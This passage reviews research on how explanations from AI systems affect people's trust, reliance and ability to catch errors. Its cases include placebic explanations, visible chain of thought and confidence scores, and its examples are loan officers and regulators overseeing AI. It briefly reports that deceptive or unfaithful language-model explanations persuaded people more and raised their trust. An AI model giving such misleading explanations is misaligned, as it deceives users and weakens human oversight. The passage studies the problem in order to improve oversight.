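Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same idea on 30 people with a background in computing. The participants used a mock-up of a diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. Ten got no explanations, and ten got empty ones, such as that the app needed her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten got explanations that mentioned calories, nutritional values and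 the system's certainty.

| Number of people, out of 10, who | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| chose the recommended salad, though the mother disliked salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Eight people felt that they understood the processing after reading text that did not describe it. Even the "real" explanations described an algorithm that did not exist, since the researchers had scripted the recommendations. Each group had only ten people, too few to estimate the effect reliably, and the researchers did not test the answers statistically. They recommend that future studies compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with none, because an apparent benefit might come from simply being given a reason.

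People do not accept every explanation they get. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked participants whether a song had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and gave some of them plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's prediction. Fewer of those people followed the AI, and participants tended to go with their own intuition. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them.

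The difference may arise because most people have opinions about songs and pictures, so they notice when a reason doesn't fit, whereas few have opinions about how a diet app should calculate. But the image experiment also shows that an explanation can make people distrust a system that works well, if its method seems strange to them.

### Longer answers and visible reasoning

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how the length of a language model's answer and how confident it sounds affect readers' judgement of it. In their experiments, 301 people read answers from three language models and estimated the probability that each was correct. The longest versions were typically 64 to 115 words, and the shortest said only something like "I am somewhat sure that the answer is A."

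Longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was correct but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability with the AUC, here the chance that someone rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. People averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement.

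The ordinary explanations left out most of the uncertainty reflected in the probabilities the models computed. The probability a model assigned to its own answer gave an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the model's explanation of the same answer reached only about 0.59 to 0.60.

Explanations also did little to help people predict a model's behavior in one small study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026). Its 28 participants predicted how GPT-4 would answer variations on a question. When they saw GPT-4's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. The accuracy gain was largest, at six percentage points, for questions that added context to the original.

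A visible chain of thought seems to have similar effects. Reviewing earlier work, Karny and colleagues report that showing people a model's reasoning increased their trust, their confidence in their decisions and their willingness to take its advice when the reasoning was correct. But trust depended mainly on whether people agreed with the model's output, and less on the quality of the reasoning. Users of a separate interface, which let them edit the reasoning as a diagram, felt more in control and more aware of its assumptions. Most of these results are about how people felt, so a bank would still need to find out whether its loan officers caught more errors.

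In a 2025 study by Danry and colleagues, cited by Karny and colleagues, deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. Unfaithful explanations also raised people's trust in the AI. Deceptive explanations may be more persuasive because someone who is free to invent reasons can choose the most convincing ones, while someone explaining honestly sometimes has to include awkward facts.

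### Why fluent reasons persuade

Readers can quickly tell whether an explanation is coherent, but they need another source of information to judge whether it is true, and they often have none. Most of Kim and colleagues' participants didn't know the answers to the questions, so they could only assess how convincing Theta sounded. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with little time or knowledge relied on superficial signs such as fluency, and language models are extremely fluent.

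The loan officer is in a worse position than these participants because he finds out whether a borrower has defaulted only months or years later. If he refuses the loan, he never learns whether she would have repaid it. He could therefore accept thousands of mistaken refusals, each with a sensible explanation, without seeing any evidence of a problem.

People also overrate their own understanding. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People rated their understanding lower after trying to write down, step by step, how one worked. Users who read an explanation of an AI's output rarely have to explain the output themselves, so they may never discover what they haven't understood.

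In the experiment with the swapped faces, which Petter Johansson and colleagues published in 2005, participants missed most of the swaps, a failure psychologists call *choice blindness*. Their reasons for choices they had not made were about as detailed and confident as their reasons for real ones. Some mentioned earrings that only the woman they had rejected was wearing. A listener who didn't know about the swap could not have told the invented reasons from the genuine ones, and because the speakers weren't lying, there was no sign of dishonesty to notice.

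The experiment doesn't prove that language models invent reasons in the same way, but it shows that an explanation can be wrong even when it sounds right and comes from the person who made the choice. People routinely accept each other's explanations on those grounds, and they seem to trust chatbots' explanations in the same way. When Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT, nine believed its answers included a more or less faithful account of how it had arrived at them. Several participants who knew more about language models rejected the idea.

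Šekrst and Geld compare such explanations to the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine that Wolfgang von Kempelen built in the eighteenth century. Before a game, Kempelen opened the cabinet to show the audience its gears, while a chess master hidden inside moved out of sight. The gears were real, but the chess master chose the moves. Šekrst and Geld think showing the gears was the most convincing part of the trick.

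### Explanations that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps people check the answer. Suppose someone has to decide whether a maze has a way through, and an AI recommends "yes". Without an explanation, he must trust the AI or solve the maze himself. If the AI also draws a path, he can trace it in a few seconds. The answer is right if the path is clear, but if it goes through a wall, he knows to look for himself, since there may still be another way through.

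Small changes to the task can remove this benefit. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a person shown a path to only one exit can't compare it with paths to the other two. Fok and Weld predict that the explanation would help only if it showed the shortest path to every exit.

The same kind of explanation may help with one question but not another. An AI that says Einstein was born in Ulm can highlight the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that gives his birthplace, and the reader needs nothing more to check the answer. An AI that classes a film review as positive can highlight praise for the special effects, but this doesn't show that the review is positive, because the critic may go on to call the film terrible.

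Fok and Weld applied this idea to 29 results from earlier experiments, looking for *complementary performance*, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Explanations produced it in the five cases where Fok and Weld judged that people could use them to check the answer, but not in 21 of the other 24. In the remaining three, people did just as well with only the AI's recommendation and its confidence.

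The theory seems to match the results almost too well, and Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed checking. That decision isn't always obvious. For example, they classed written reasons as checkable for trivia questions but not for logic problems. Classifying the explanations before seeing the results would be a better test. Still, the theory explains why highlighted words and lists of important features failed to help people in so many studies.

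An unfaithful explanation can still be useful for a single decision if it helps a person check the AI's answer. For example, someone who can see that a path through a maze is clear can rely on it, even if the AI didn't find the path the way its explanation describes. But this works only for questions about the world, not for questions about how the AI reached its decision, such as whether an applicant's postcode counted against her.

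Kim and colleagues' results for sources support the theory. Links without an explanation reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with right ones. The links led to real and mostly accurate pages. Fake or irrelevant sources could increase agreement with wrong answers by making them look reliable to people who don't open the links. In the study, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may also have been more careful in other ways.

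Contradictions also help readers reject wrong answers, because readers can spot them without knowing the right answer. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People still accepted 69.7% of the answers refuted by their own explanations, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations. The researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, so those three questions may have differed in other ways.

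### Showing a confidence figure

A developer can instead show how likely the output is to be correct. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which the AI's recommendation came with this likelihood as a percentage, and some people also received an explanation. The researchers recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes.

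People given the recommendation and the percentage did better on all three tasks than people or the AI working alone. For beer reviews, they were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for people alone. With highlighted words added to explain the AI's choice, they were right 88% of the time. None of the explanations, including some written by an expert, made people significantly more accurate on any task than the recommendation and percentage did.

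For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's choice made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. For book reviews, it made them about 5% more accurate. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily spot the AI's mistakes on book reviews, which may have taught them to rely on it less. Whether explanations cause overreliance therefore seems to depend on what people already know.

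The percentage was informative, since seven of the AI's eight mistakes on the 50 beer reviews were among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident. But the model's original confidence figures were unreliable, and the researchers had to correct them using other examples. The experiment also had no group that saw the recommendation without the percentage, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the percentage. Participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, which would have helped them work out what the percentages meant, but a loan officer doesn't get such feedback.

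Bansal and colleagues also asked people how useful they had found the AI. For beer reviews, 57% found it useful when they saw only the AI's confidence percentage, compared with 70% when they also got expert explanations that presented the other side whenever confidence was low. The explanations did not make their decisions more accurate, so user satisfaction would have been a poor basis for choosing between the two systems.

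Wording can also convey a model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues selected responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" for a low probability. People who read these responses were much better at judging which answers were likely to be correct, but they didn't answer more of the multiple-choice questions correctly. They lacked the knowledge to improve on a doubtful answer. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people were right 33% of the time when they overruled the model, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A model's expression of doubt is more useful to someone who can ask an expert or postpone the decision.

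*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) describes large randomised experiments in which laypeople learned a model's accuracy on test data, a single score for the whole system, and then saw how the model performed. According to a summary from the Inclusive Design Research Centre, both the stated and the observed accuracy affected their trust, and the effect of the stated accuracy could change with what people observed.

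People can therefore learn from experience to distrust a misleading accuracy score, but they are much less likely to learn to distrust a misleading safety score. Someone who uses a chatbot a few hundred times will probably see no dangerous failure, whether the true rate is one in 10,000 or one in a million. These experiments didn't test alignment scores, so how much people rely on them is still unknown, but users would have little chance to discover that such a score was wrong. Even an accurate score is an average over many outputs, so users can't tell from it which output to question.

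### The loan officer as a safeguard

A bank might hope to meet the AI Act's requirement for human oversight by giving its loan officers an explanation of each prediction. The experiments suggest that these explanations could make the officers rely on the model too readily. Fok and Weld consider it naive to think that people provide meaningful oversight if explanations merely lead them to trust the system blindly.

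The bank could give the officer facts that he can check. If the explanation is "A debt of £8,000, recorded on 3 March", he can check whether the applicant has repaid it, whereas "Mainly your short credit history" gives him nothing to verify. Nobody can verify that she will default, but he can find out whether the prediction is based on a mistake.

The bank could also have the officer reach a provisional decision before he sees the prediction. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study by Green and Chen in which people performed best when they had to do this. They then had a reason to examine the explanation whenever the AI disagreed with them. But this takes more of the officer's time, and banks often buy such systems to save that time.

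The officer's performance is hard to judge from outcomes. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications that get the same prediction, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. If the bank calls reliance appropriate whenever the prediction turns out to be right, the officer was right to follow it in one case and wrong in the other, although he couldn't tell them apart. They propose asking instead whether he relies on the model in the kinds of cases where it can be expected to do better than he would. They compare this to photographers who leave the camera on automatic exposure but override it in snow, where they know it tends to fail. To do the same, the loan officer needs to know which kinds of applicant the model gets wrong.

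The bank can test the safeguard directly by mixing some predictions it knows are wrong into the officer's work and counting how many he catches. It must do this before any real applicant is affected, for instance by using old applications whose outcomes it already knows.

### A regulator who reads an explanation as testimony

A regulator who receives a description of a model's activations is in much the same position as Kim and colleagues' participants. The text is fluent and about something she doesn't know, and she has few ways to check it. If she treats it as testimony, she trusts it more than she should. A court can question a witness, compare her account with other evidence and punish her for lying. The regulator can't do any of this with a verbaliser's paragraph, although she can question the company that submitted it.

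Expertise may protect her somewhat, since the participants who refused to read ChatGPT's answers as accounts of its own processing were the better-informed ones. But it gives her no independent record of what the model did. The equivalent of Theta's links would be access to the model, so that she or an inspector could rerun it with different inputs or change the state that the explanation describes.

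She should also ask for several descriptions of the same activation. If they contradict one another, as when a natural language autoencoder gave different real names for Jonn Hart, she will know that at least one is wrong, even without the original text. A company that submits only the most coherent description would remove the one warning that a reader can notice without help.
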